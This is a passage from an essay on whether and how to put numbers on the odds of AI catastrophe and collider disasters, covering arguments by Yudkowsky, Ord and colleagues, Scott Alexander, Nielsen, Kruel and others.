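Even independent tries wouldn't be enough if one unFriendly AI could destroy humanity. If each of the twenty tries had a 20% chance of producing a Friendly AI, about sixteen would produce unFriendly ones, and the chance of all twenty being Friendly would be around one in a hundred trillion. Each extra try would increase the risk to humanity. Goertzel's plan therefore also needed distance to protect people from the failures, which would be difficult if the failed AIs were superintelligent.

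Yudkowsky ended by explaining that he was so hard on the idea because it seemed to him "yet another excuse for not knowing how to build a Friendly AI". A builder who can't solve the problem can admit to a 1% chance of success and carry on. That is a fair worry about motives, but the estimate is a poor excuse for carrying on. If it is right, the AI is 99% likely not to be Friendly and there is a very good reason not to switch it on.

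### Catching a ball

Yudkowsky (2008) made the case more carefully in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He objected to people making up a number, applying the laws of probability to it, and adopting the result as their belief. He still thought that no one could escape those laws, and that the correct calculations had well-defined answers, even though some of them would be too difficult for a superintelligence.

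His main example was catching a flying ball. A player could in principle assign a probability to every spot where the ball might land, update them all with each glance, and calculate the best muscle movements, but he would do better to let his brain catch the ball in its usual way. The Dutch book argument would still apply to him. If he had to choose between winning $10,000 if the ball landed in a certain square and winning $10,000 if a die came up six, his choices among such gambles would need to fit consistent probabilities, or he could end up accepting a sure loss. But catching the ball matters more to a baseball player than being consistent.

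Yudkowsky concluded from this that "numbers should come from numbers", meaning that people shouldn't use a non-numerical procedure to produce what looks like a numerical probability. He admitted that putting a figure on a gut feeling can help. It may expose an inconsistency or the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. But he denied that the translation makes the figure reliable. Events that a person's gut feeling puts at "one in a thousand" don't necessarily happen about once in a thousand times.

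Catching a ball is a skill that works better without numbers, but a professional has caught thousands of balls and found out within seconds each time whether he was right. Nobody has practiced surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky wanted people to use their gut "the way it was meant to be used", but evolution didn't prepare anyone's gut for AI or particle physics. In these cases, leaving out the number avoids false precision, but the feeling behind it is still untrained.

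The rule is also less strict than it sounds. Yudkowsky thought that any numerical foundation was likely to be better than a vague feeling, because "humans are terrible statisticians", so he would presumably have welcomed a crude count of past cases. The kind of foundation a number has therefore matters, and the probabilities he attacked in the essay had more of a foundation than he acknowledged.

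### The collider argument

Those probabilities concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start up in 2008. Some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had published several arguments that this couldn't happen. At the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks that year, a speaker replied that the arguments might be wrong. By Yudkowsky's account, the speaker gave at least a one in a thousand chance that the theory, model or calculations contained an error, and at least a one in a thousand chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did.

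Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the reasoning in full a few months later. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

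The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so it can't sensibly be rejected. It is also a useful corrective to extremely small probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that takes up the argument, reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> at the same conference. No one has ever produced an argument that reliable. If there is even a one in a trillion chance that somebody made a relevant mistake, the 10<sup>-40</sup> figure is almost useless for deciding how worried to be.

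Ord and colleagues argued that a mistake in a moderate risk estimate could just as easily make the true risk lower as higher, but that a mistake in a tiny estimate is more likely to make it higher, because nearly every other value is higher than an estimate close to zero. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, gave the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning at 999,999,999 in a billion. If the model has a bug, the best estimate moves back toward whatever a person would have believed without it, perhaps 50%. Alexander noted that lotteries are different. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance is one in a billion, and a mistake about how the lottery works is as likely to hurt Bob as to help him.

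Ord and colleagues had some data to start from when estimating P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed. One study of a large medical database estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

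Collider safety arguments have also contained a relevant mistake. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier American machine, started up, physicists argued that it was safe because natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who asks this question lives on a planet that has survived, however common such disasters are.

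None of this is a proper frequency for physics safety papers, but Yudkowsky's description of the numbers as "pulled out of thin air" is too harsh for P(not A). It is much fairer for P(X|not A), because nobody has a collection of failed safety arguments from which to count how often catastrophe followed. Ord and colleagues conceded that "we really have very little idea" what value to give that term.

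Ord and colleagues instead asked how low P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If the collider destroyed the Earth, at least 6.5 billion people would die. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Then P(X|not A) multiplied by P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed, must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume that without a substantive argument. They called the figures purely illustrative and said they would welcome further safety arguments that reduced the risk.

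This is a better way to use rough numbers than Yudkowsky's description suggests. People only have to ask whether they are confident that the risk falls below the limit, without having to believe that it is one in a million. But putting P(X|not A) below 0.15% isn't obviously bold.

If a safety argument fails because of a misplaced decimal point, a person who relied on it should go back to their earlier estimate of the risk. For most physics experiments, that estimate is far below 0.15%. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in a safety argument, but after correcting it, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Many people had also argued that the collider must be safe from black holes because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. Alexander pointed out that black holes from cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from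 the collider might not. Physicists answered this objection with a more complicated argument about white dwarf stars, and still concluded that the collider was safe.

If someone listed two million incompatible ways for the world to end tomorrow and gave each a probability of one in a million, the total would be 200%, which is impossible. So the chance that an argument against a fear is wrong can't justify giving every fear the same minimum probability of one in a million.

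Yudkowsky said he objected to the reasoning only because the numbers gave it an air of authority. He wanted people to debate a general rule instead, one that would ban physics experiments whenever nobody can be absolutely certain that they are safe. He thought this would lead people to consider more consequences and remember more historical cases. That seems like good advice, but people can follow it and still estimate the risk. Ord and colleagues supported their estimate with Castle Bravo, the sort of case he wanted people to remember. They also denied that their reasoning would ban everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would, so the two risks cancel.

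His most serious charge was that the argument could never end. Once people accept "maybe the analysis is wrong, and who knows what happens then", no physics paper can remove the doubt. He found it disingenuous to suggest that a bit more analysis would settle the matter, and he gave a 75% probability that the speakers would have used the same numbers whatever physicists had published. He probably meant that figure as a joke, since the essay argues against made-up probabilities.

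Ord and colleagues agreed that some doubt always remains, but answered that independent arguments can reduce it. The main black hole study contained three. The first was that black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge quickly. Black holes from the collider could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless only if they lost their charge quickly. The third was that, if both of these claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion.

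That calculation assumes the layers fail independently, an assumption Yudkowsky had rejected for Goertzel's AIs. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that all three layers rest on the same mistake, then the chance that they all fail is at least one in 10,000, however many more layers of the same kind physicists add. New papers can therefore reduce the doubt a great deal only if they rely on different assumptions. Yudkowsky was right that more papers eventually stop helping, but the numbers can change before then, which he had denied.

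Ord and colleagues admitted that their argument also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that people should take reports at face value. The one in a billion risk would still become about one in ten million, because the remaining 10% chance of a one in a million risk adds far more to the total. The collider's years of running without incident since then don't refute them, because someone who put the risk at one in a million would have expected the same.

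### A million statements

Yudkowsky admitted that his attitudes to the risk from the Large Hadron Collider were inconsistent. He would have been much more alarmed by a lottery device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider, which suggests he thought the collider's risk was below one in a million. But he didn't believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests he thought the risk was higher.

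He left the two beliefs inconsistent. He wrote that forcing them to agree would be like scribbling on one of two conflicting maps until it matched the other. He wanted to change his mind only when he could see that the change would make him more accurate.

A bookmaker could take advantage of this. Suppose Yudkowsky believes that ten of the million statements are false, but doesn't know which. The bookmaker plans to draw one at random and destroy the world if it is false. Yudkowsky would rather face the lottery device's one in a million risk than this ten in a million risk, so he pays a dollar to switch. The bookmaker then draws a statement and shows it to him. Whichever it is, he is as confident in it as he is in the collider's safety, so he pays another dollar to switch back, which leaves him two dollars poorer and facing the risk he started with.

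Yudkowsky's refusal to resolve this inconsistency is more reasonable than it sounds. He could become consistent either by worrying more about the collider or by trusting himself more on the million statements, and if he chose the wrong one he would be consistently wrong. Still, somebody had to decide whether to switch on the collider, and the two beliefs could lead to different decisions. He also noticed the inconsistency only because he had compared his feelings with a definite number. He had conceded that this was one of the benefits of using numbers, but it seems more important than he made it sound.

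In September 2008, Yudkowsky asked in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* how many times the collider would have to break down before people suspected that it would destroy the world if it worked. If it would, the only people left to observe it would be those who had seen it fail. Suppose a harmless collider has a 50% chance of failing each time. On this reasoning, twenty failures in a row would raise the odds that it was deadly by a factor of about a million. Someone who would then think it equally likely to be deadly or harmless must have started with odds of about one in a million. Many people reject this use of survival as evidence, but it shows how a person might derive a number from a gut feeling instead of just naming one.

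### Not calculating and not knowing

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can't calculate a probability does "NOT KNOW the probability and that is all there is to it". Whether he was right depends on what "the probability" means. If it means a frequency, such as the share of superhuman AIs that turn out Friendly, then clearly nobody knew it. If it means a person's own credence, there is no hidden fact about the world to calculate. Yudkowsky seems to have meant the credence that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same evidence. People certainly can't work that out exactly, but it doesn't follow that they know nothing about it.

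For example, Yudkowsky couldn't calculate the collider's risk, but he said it worried him less than a one in a million lottery. A person who can make a few comparisons like this has a rough range for the probability, as Karnofsky had when he priced his imaginary ticket on self-driving cars. Alexander has also defended probabilities for one-off events on his blog Astral Codex Ten, using examples that include a presidential election and the destruction of humanity by AI. The odds of these events can't be calculated like those of drawing a colored ball from an urn, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody could tell a likely election winner from an unlikely one.

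The calibration research doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's conclusion either. It may show that people's made-up numbers are far too confident, but people can respond by giving less confident numbers. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander used similar findings to criticize people who think they can predict the future of AI with one-in-a-million accuracy. The same evidence counts against someone who avoids numbers but says that AI will "surely" be safe.

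The argument still works as a warning against relying too heavily on a made-up number. Ord later published his own rough odds of existential catastrophes, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his request that readers not treat them as precise. He wanted to show the right order of magnitude. For AI, that can be enough to show that the danger is serious. If someone's honest range for the chance of disaster is 5% to 60%, even 5% is a good reason to take it seriously.

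It isn't enough for the collider, because if P(not A) is one in a thousand, and P(X|not A) could be anything from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths runs from about 6,500 down to far less than one. The decision depends on where in that range the true value lies, which nobody could estimate. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) discusses a more recent argument with the same weakness, which it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". According to this argument, if a theory implies that the stakes are astronomically high, even 1% credence in the theory makes the stakes high in expectation. Choosing 1% over one in a million or one in a trillion requires a reason, even though 1% sounds modest.

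## The argument for stating a number anyway

In July 2010 Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, told a mailing list on existential risk why he gave probabilities where other people used vague phrases. He argued that people can record a probability, check it and update it as evidence comes in, but can't update "pretty likely" without first turning it into a number. He asked people to "stop taking the numbers so damn seriously", complained that futurists who avoided them hedged until they had said almost nothing, and wrote, "Futurists, stick your neck out!" That November, Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu (2010), quoted part of this plea in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* on the forum LessWrong and asked the Institute for numbers of its own.

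Anissimov's argument is very good for ordinary forecasts. It's weaker for an existential outcome, which happens once and may leave nobody to check the forecast. But a person's view of AI includes many smaller beliefs that people can check within a few years, such as how long computer chips will keep improving. Anissimov had just spent time on a tool that split up beliefs about AI this way.

### The Uncertain Future

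In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented a web-based tool called The Uncertain Future as a remedy for telling a single story about the future. They complained that the best-known futurists each considered one scenario, often with great confidence, while others were just as confident of a different one. Even experts tend to put too much trust in a scenario that is easy to picture.

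Users of the site tried to answer the question "When will human-level AI be invented?" As The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* explains, they estimated whether such an AI was possible in principle, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, and whether a nuclear war or other catastrophe might interrupt the research or "brain-boosting methods" might speed it up. For most questions they entered a spread of values instead of a single guess. Beside a question about nuclear war, for example, they could read expert opinions and adopt them if they had no view of their own.

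The site then combined the answers year by year up to 2070. *A5 Math*, one of its technical pages, gives the formula for an AI that copies the human brain:

P(brain-like AI by 2030) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by 2030) × P(enough knowledge of the brain by 2030)

The hardware term had three parts. There was enough hardware if computing power per dollar, multiplied by the best-funded project's budget, exceeded the computing power a brain-like AI would need.

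Suppose a user's answers implied probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% for the three terms. Brain-like AI would then have a 9% chance of existing by 2030. If the user also gave AI of any other design a 10% chance, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.91 × 0.9, or about 18%, because the site treated the two routes as independent. The site accounted for smarter researchers by speeding up the timeline, which might raise the figure to 20%. The last step, in *A10 Math*, added disasters. With a 15% chance of a disaster by 2030, the chance that either AI or a disaster had ended business as usual was 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.15, or 32%.

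That last figure was the questionnaire's final result, a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive based on the user's answers. It is easy to misread as a probability of survival, but the model left open whether the AI would be Friendly. The figure also has nothing to do with the Institute's own chance of success.

The tool was still useful. Rayhawk and colleagues found that, for many users, the story they thought most likely had only a minority of the total probability. The arithmetic is simple, but people easily miss it. Someone who is 80% sure of each of five independent steps should be only about 33% sure of all five.

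The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* also answers people who object to stating probabilities. It says that a person can refuse to state them, but that "refusing to *have* probabilities is much harder". Someone crossing a road looks left and right for cars but doesn't look up for falling anvils. She has no records or model of anvil accidents, yet she clearly thinks cars are more likely. Similarly, nobody has data on space colonies, but people on Mars are more likely than people on Neptune. Badgers on Neptune are less likely than either, and badgers building baseball stadiums there are less likely still.

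These examples show that people can rank unprecedented events by likelihood, which is more than Yudkowsky allowed when he wrote that someone who can't calculate a probability doesn't know it. They don't show that people can turn a ranking into a number. To do that, a person has to compare the event with something whose odds are known, like a die or a lottery, and the comparison is often very rough for remote possibilities.

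The designers told people who feared being wildly wrong that guessing too high is a much less serious mistake than guessing too low. Suppose someone says 5% and the "real" figure turns out to be one in a million. That shouldn't be very surprising, because a person who says 5% already expects further evidence to bring the estimate close to zero in about 19 cases out of 20. But if someone's credence is one in a million, new evidence should raise it to 5% at most once in 50,000 such cases. This argument excuses the 5% only if it was well calibrated, meaning that about one in twenty such worries turns out to be real. If someone gives 5% to every strange idea he hears, far fewer than one in twenty will turn out to be real.

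### Kruel's demand

Kruel wanted the Institute to quantify the danger of AI, roughly as The Uncertain Future had quantified when AI would arrive. He was responding to an essay in which Goertzel attacked what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built an advanced AI would very probably wipe out humanity by accident. Kruel asked the Institute to set out "concisely and mathematically" how it had decided to make Friendly AI its top priority, including its probabilities and the reasoning behind them. He offered two models, Robin Hanson's estimate of the chance that people live in a computer simulation and an analysis by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok of how much asteroid deflection matters.

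Kruel complained that the Institute stated conclusions, such as that humanity's demise was highly likely, without the formulas that would let other people put in their own values. An AI researcher who doubted the conclusion had to read hundreds of blog posts to find where they disagreed. Kruel also thought most people would first ask why they should worry about AI when there was climate change. He wasn't hostile to the Institute, and he didn't dispute the need for one.

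A commenter called jimrandomh replied that there was no mathematics to publish. People could break the problem into pieces, but each piece would still get its probability from human intuition. Kruel answered that this was fine, because he wanted only a formula into which people could put their own intuitions, not numbers that would survive academic peer review. He also pointed out that people distinguished between other existential risks without solid numbers, and asked whether they should worry equally about occultists trying to summon supernatural powers.

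David Gerard, another commenter, agreed with Kruel but put the problem more harshly. He wrote that a made-up number is still made up after someone runs it through a formula. He had noticed that people who gave such numbers would cite "Bayesian probability calculations" and then go quiet when asked to show them.

Gerard was right, but putting guesses through a formula may still produce a better one. Suppose someone estimates three probabilities and is typically wrong by a factor of two on each. If her errors are unrelated, some will be too high and others too low, and their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That could easily be more accurate than guessing the answer directly. If all her errors go the same way, though, the product is wrong by a factor of eight. The Uncertain Future's designers acknowledged this weakness in their model. It treated a user's uncertainties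 as independent, but a person who is too optimistic about technology in general will probably be too optimistic about hardware, brain science and other specific areas.

A formula can also show people where they disagree. Suppose one person puts the chance of disaster at 39%, from 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, and another puts it at 1%, from 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.02. All six numbers are guesses, but the two people can see that they agree about the first two steps and can spend their time on the third. This seems to me the main thing Kruel was asking for, and Gerard's point doesn't count against it.

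People at the Institute were less interested. Michael Vassar, its president, gave his "professional opinion" that such a paper wouldn't be useful, though he was happy for Kruel to try writing it. Carl Shulman, a researcher there, said he would try to write up the rough calculations that had motivated him, if he found the time. He also recalled that Bostrom had estimated about a 50% chance of AI by 2100, and about a 20% chance of an existential disaster if it arrived. Multiplying the two gives 10%, but readers learn more about Bostrom's reasoning from the separate estimates than they would from the 10% alone.

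Goertzel liked the idea of a formal write-up but predicted that it would disappoint the Institute. Because people knew so little about the premises, he expected the probability distribution for the conclusion to be "verrrrrrry broad". He thought no one could say confidently that building an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would almost certainly end badly, or that it almost certainly wouldn't.

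That result would have counted against both the Scary Idea and the view that AI is obviously safe. People can also make decisions with a broad distribution. If someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 20%, her credence in a disaster is the average, about 10%, and she can act on that.

Shulman agreed with both of Goertzel's statements but thought a different question was more relevant. He asked whether a good long-term outcome would become more or less likely if Goertzel's own design were, to the surprise of nearly everyone in the field, close to producing an "artificial toddler". Someone can judge whether the project would raise or lower humanity's odds without knowing what those odds are.

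Kruel went on to collect numbers himself. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, he interviewed 37 experts from 2011 onward. Other people eventually built the kind of model he had wanted. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes one that assigns explicit probability distributions to the steps of a 2022 argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Readers can explore the model in software.

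Another calculation came out much as Goertzel had predicted. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* let its inputs vary over several orders of magnitude and gave a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates thought a single average was misleading here and preferred to say that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. That description is useful but can also mislead. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%, the risk is probably below 3%, but anyone deciding what to do should use the average, which is about 13%.

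### The lowest and highest reasonable odds

The physicist Michael Nielsen found a way to use guesses without having to trust any one of them. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, split the Singularity into three events. In A, people build computers with at least human intelligence within 100 years. In B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent. In C, this transforms the world until it is unrecognizable. C requires B, and B requires A, so:

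P(C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B)

For each term, Nielsen asked what lowest and highest values he could take seriously. He could imagine a skeptic who gave human-level AI a 20% chance, but he thought justifying 1% would require a deep insight into how human thought works that nobody yet had. He rejected 99% because there might be an unknown obstacle, or civilization might suffer a major setback during the century. He also worked out a narrower range for people with more moderate views.

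| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| P(C), the product | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

The lowest result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500, and the highest is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Nielsen had met intelligent people who were certain that the Singularity was nonsense, and others who were just as certain that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. The range is huge, but if his limits are right, neither group is entitled to its certainty. Even to reach one in 500, a person has to be as skeptical as is reasonable about all three steps.

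Commenters on the essay found a weakness in its method. One added a step between B and C, that the superintelligent machines would care about the physical world at all rather than disappear into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that this changed nothing, because P(C|B) equals the product of the two new terms. The equation does hold, but the extra step changes the range his method produces. If each new term gets a range of 0.2 to 0.9, as the commenter pointed out, their product runs from 0.04 to 0.81, and the lowest reasonable chance of a Singularity falls from 0.2% to 0.04%. With ten steps and a minimum of 10% for each, it would fall to one in ten billion.

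So the limits depend partly on how many steps someone chooses to list. Considering each new step separately avoids this problem. Splitting a step in two doesn't make anyone more ignorant, so each half should usually get a higher range than the whole step.

Another commenter worried that the method would give respectable odds to any "tea-cups in the sky" just because nobody could disprove them. Nielsen took the example literally. A teacup orbiting the Earth seemed to him more likely than one in a million, since astronauts carry personal items and one might have taken a cup along as a joke. A teapot orbiting Saturn seemed less likely, because very few spacecraft had gone there and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. He was willing to accept tiny probabilities if someone had a reason for them.

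A third commenter, who worked on AI, said the inputs were so uncertain that the real range might be 0.0001% to 99%, or "maybe it will happen, maybe it won't". He then gave his own opinion that the probability was "high" that it would happen in the next 20 years. His answer is a clear example of what Anissimov was complaining about, because he had a credence and a date, but no one could tell whether "high" meant 60% or 95%.

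Nielsen's numbers are also easy to update. AI has advanced so much since he wrote that a 10% chance of human-level AI within a century is no longer a reasonable estimate. If the lowest reasonable value for P(A) is now 0.9, the bottom of the range rises from 0.2% to 1.8% without any change to the other two steps. But Nielsen's C is a transformed world, which could be wonderful or fatal, so estimating humanity's chance of survival would take at least one more guess.

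### One in a million

Scott Alexander thought many people who rejected moderate odds were really holding extreme ones. The Global Priorities Project had published an online AI risk calculator, and the lowest probability of dangerous superintelligence users could choose was 0.01%. People complained that this minimum was far too high. One put the chance of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less".

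Alexander answered with the test Yudkowsky had put to Goertzel in 2004, which was to make a million equally difficult predictions and get only about one wrong. At 25 predictions to a page, a million would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, all on questions like whether anyone will find a simple technological fix for global warming. Yudkowsky had used the test to argue against making up numbers, but Alexander used it to argue for making up less extreme ones.

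He also showed how much a person commits to by giving a tiny probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that they would then build a human-level AI this century. That route alone gives human-level AI a one in 10,000 chance this century. Or suppose there is a 10% chance that the hard part of building a mind is getting as far as a rat's brain, and a 10% chance that researchers get that far this century. That gives one in 100. Anyone who says one in a million has implicitly dismissed both routes and every other one, probably without having thought of them. These inputs are pure guesses, but they don't need to be accurate. Even if the second route's combined probability were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure would be one in 10,000, still well above one in a million.

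Tiny probabilities are fine when a good model supports them. Alexander argued that if about 5,000 great theorems have stood for an average of 200 years and nobody has ever overturned one, the chance of somebody disproving Pythagoras's theorem next year is probably below one in a million. The skeptics about AI had no such model, and AI's progress since then has made the commenter's estimate look absurd.

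Refusing to give any number can hide the same overconfidence, because someone who calls the risk unknowable and then acts as if it were zero has in effect estimated it at zero. Some people argued against discussing AI risk because it involved "Knightian uncertainty", the kind that nobody can express as odds. Alexander replied that a bank loses the same dollars whether the loss comes from ordinary or Knightian uncertainty. Not knowing the odds is a reason to be less confident that nothing will go wrong.

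This is a good argument against complacency, but we can't always infer people's credences from their behavior. A woman might think that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and still do nothing about it, because she sees no way to change the outcome. The Uncertain Future makes a similar mistake in suggesting that how much people worry about AI depends on exactly how plausible they find it. It also depends on whether they think worrying will help.

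Alexander later defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, arguing in part that a probability doesn't describe how much information somebody has, and doesn't have to. For example, one coin might be fair and another might have either two heads or two tails, with nobody knowing which. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, so a gambler should accept the same bets on either. But after one toss she would know what the second coin's later tosses will be, while the chance of heads on the fair coin would still be 50%. A single number is therefore enough for placing a bet now, but not for deciding whether to wait and learn more first. Waiting and doing more research is often an option with AI, so a person who says "30%" should also say how easily she would change her mind.

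Some critics think people can make decisions without such numbers. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, recommends proposing ideas, criticizing them, and choosing whichever one survives best. If several survive, people should keep criticizing them until only one does. This is a sensible way to choose between scientific theories, and it would probably have improved many arguments on SL4. It's less helpful when people have to decide before they've ruled out all but one idea. A family deciding whether to leave before a hurricane can't keep criticizing two forecasts until one of them fails. They have to ask how likely the storm is to hit and how bad it would be if it did.

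### Karnofsky's Bayesian mindset

Holden Karnofsky's "Bayesian mindset" is an attempt to turn all this into a practical habit. People translate an opinion into something they expect to observe, put a probability on it, and decide how much they would value or dislike the result. "This bill is bad for America" might become "this bill will lead to a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years". Two people who disagree about the bill can then find out whether they expect different outcomes or care about different things.

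He gave an example in which nearly every number was a guess. In February 2021 he was deciding whether to visit two friends indoors. He guessed that catching COVID-19 would mean a 1 in 500 chance of losing 50 years of life, a 10% chance of something as bad as losing a year, and a 50% chance of losing two weeks. Together these made an expected loss of about 80 days. He put his chance of catching it on the visit at 1 in 2,000, so the expected loss from the visit was about an hour of life.

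The formula produced a guess, as Gerard said it would, but a useful one. Most people Karnofsky knew were either extremely cautious or extremely carefree, and neither attitude distinguishes a visit whose risk is equivalent to losing an hour from one equivalent to losing a month. If his estimate of an hour was wrong by a factor of five, the true loss was between 12 minutes and five hours, which is still precise enough to show that panic was unwarranted. But unlike anyone estimating the risk from superhuman AI, he could draw on data from the millions of people who had already caught COVID-19, including how many had died.

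Karnofsky called the mindset an early-stage idea with little evidence behind it, and thought it could lead people to neglect knowledge that is hard to put into numbers. For example, an experienced manager might feel sure that giving an employee two bosses will go wrong without being able to predict how. He also warned that people often give an unlikely event a 1% or 10% chance "just because who knows", even if they privately consider it almost impossible. He called these "modesty probabilities" and said they leave people open to the "nontrivial probability gambit".

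That warning applies to Nielsen's lower limits. He stopped at 10% for the first two steps because he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to go lower. If a skeptic could justify 1% for each, the bottom of the range would drop from one in 500 to one in 50,000. Nielsen would say that the skeptic has to explain where such confidence comes from. The skeptic could fairly answer that not understanding something is a poor reason to give it a 10% chance of happening.

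## The dispute over the Singularity Institute's own odds, 2010 to 2013

In 2004 Yudkowsky objected to invented odds because he thought nobody could know the odds. Between 2010 and 2013, when people asked how likely his own project was to succeed, he declined to answer for a different reason. He said the question distracted from the work. Most of them were sympathetic to the Singularity Institute, and some were deciding whether to donate. A few months before Kruel asked the Institute to publish a calculation, another LessWrong member gave his own estimate, which was extremely low.

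### One in a billion

In August 2010 a mathematician who wrote as Multifoliaterose published *The Importance of Self-Doubt*. He argued that people flatter themselves by default, so anyone who wants accurate beliefs should take some pride in doubting themselves. In high school he had believed he was destined to save the human race, and he worried that Yudkowsky also overestimated his own importance. In 2014 he added a note regretting the essay's "unnecessary negative connotations" and saying that its criticisms didn't apply to MIRI as it was at the time of the note.

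Yudkowsky asked whether this meant nobody was ever allowed to believe they were saving the world. He thought people should evaluate the factual premises, and not rule out a conclusion because of what believing it would suggest about someone's psychology. That's fair, because if only one astronomer has noticed an approaching asteroid, she is right to think her work is extremely important.

But Multifoliaterose also disagreed with Yudkowsky about the facts. He put Yudkowsky's chance of "succeeding in playing a critical role" in his Friendly AI project at less than 10<sup>-9</sup>, or one in a billion. Yudkowsky said he wished the laws of argument allowed him to declare victory at that point and go home. He then asked what Multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky didn't.

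One commenter answered with three rough guesses. He gave a 10% chance that general AI was easy enough for the world to build in the next few decades. If it was, he gave a 1% chance that a team of "supergeniuses" could build the Friendly kind first, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would manage to put such a team together:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

That is 100,000 times Multifoliaterose's figure. The commenter added that a person didn't have to accept this model for it to change their estimate. Someone who is 90% sure that the chance is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, should estimate it at about 1 in 100,000 overall.

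Multifoliaterose replied that similar remarks "could be used to justify nearly anything". He had a point, because a man who says he's a month away from a perpetual motion machine could offer the same three percentages, and we shouldn't give his model a 10% chance of being right. Friendly AI is more plausible than perpetual motion, since no known law of physics forbids it. So the calculation is a good reason to think that one in a billion is too low, but it doesn't do much to support 1 in 10,000.

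Another commenter worked out how many rivals Yudkowsky would need for the figure to be right. His own estimate of the chance of general AI in the not-too-distant future was 80%, but he was willing to go as low as 1%. He supposed that there would be ten critical roles, and that they would go at random to people about as qualified as Yudkowsky. If there are *N* such people, then:

0.01 × 10/*N* = 10<sup>-9</sup>, so *N* = 100 million

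By his count, only 3.3 million people worked in computing and mathematical occupations, and perhaps 1% of them had heard of Friendly AI. With 33,000 candidates, the formula gives about three in a million.

Multifoliaterose objected that mathematicians differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude, so the roles wouldn't be assigned at random. He also complained that the calculation assumed Friendly AI would arrive before the unFriendly kind. Both objections matter, because if the first general AI has a 1% chance of being Friendly, and Yudkowsky is thirty times less likely than the average candidate to get a critical role, the answer does come out at one in a billion. But to reach that figure, a person has to combine a 1% chance of general AI with a 1% chance that it's Friendly, and also think that Yudkowsky was a much worse candidate than 33,000 people who mostly weren't working on the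 problem.

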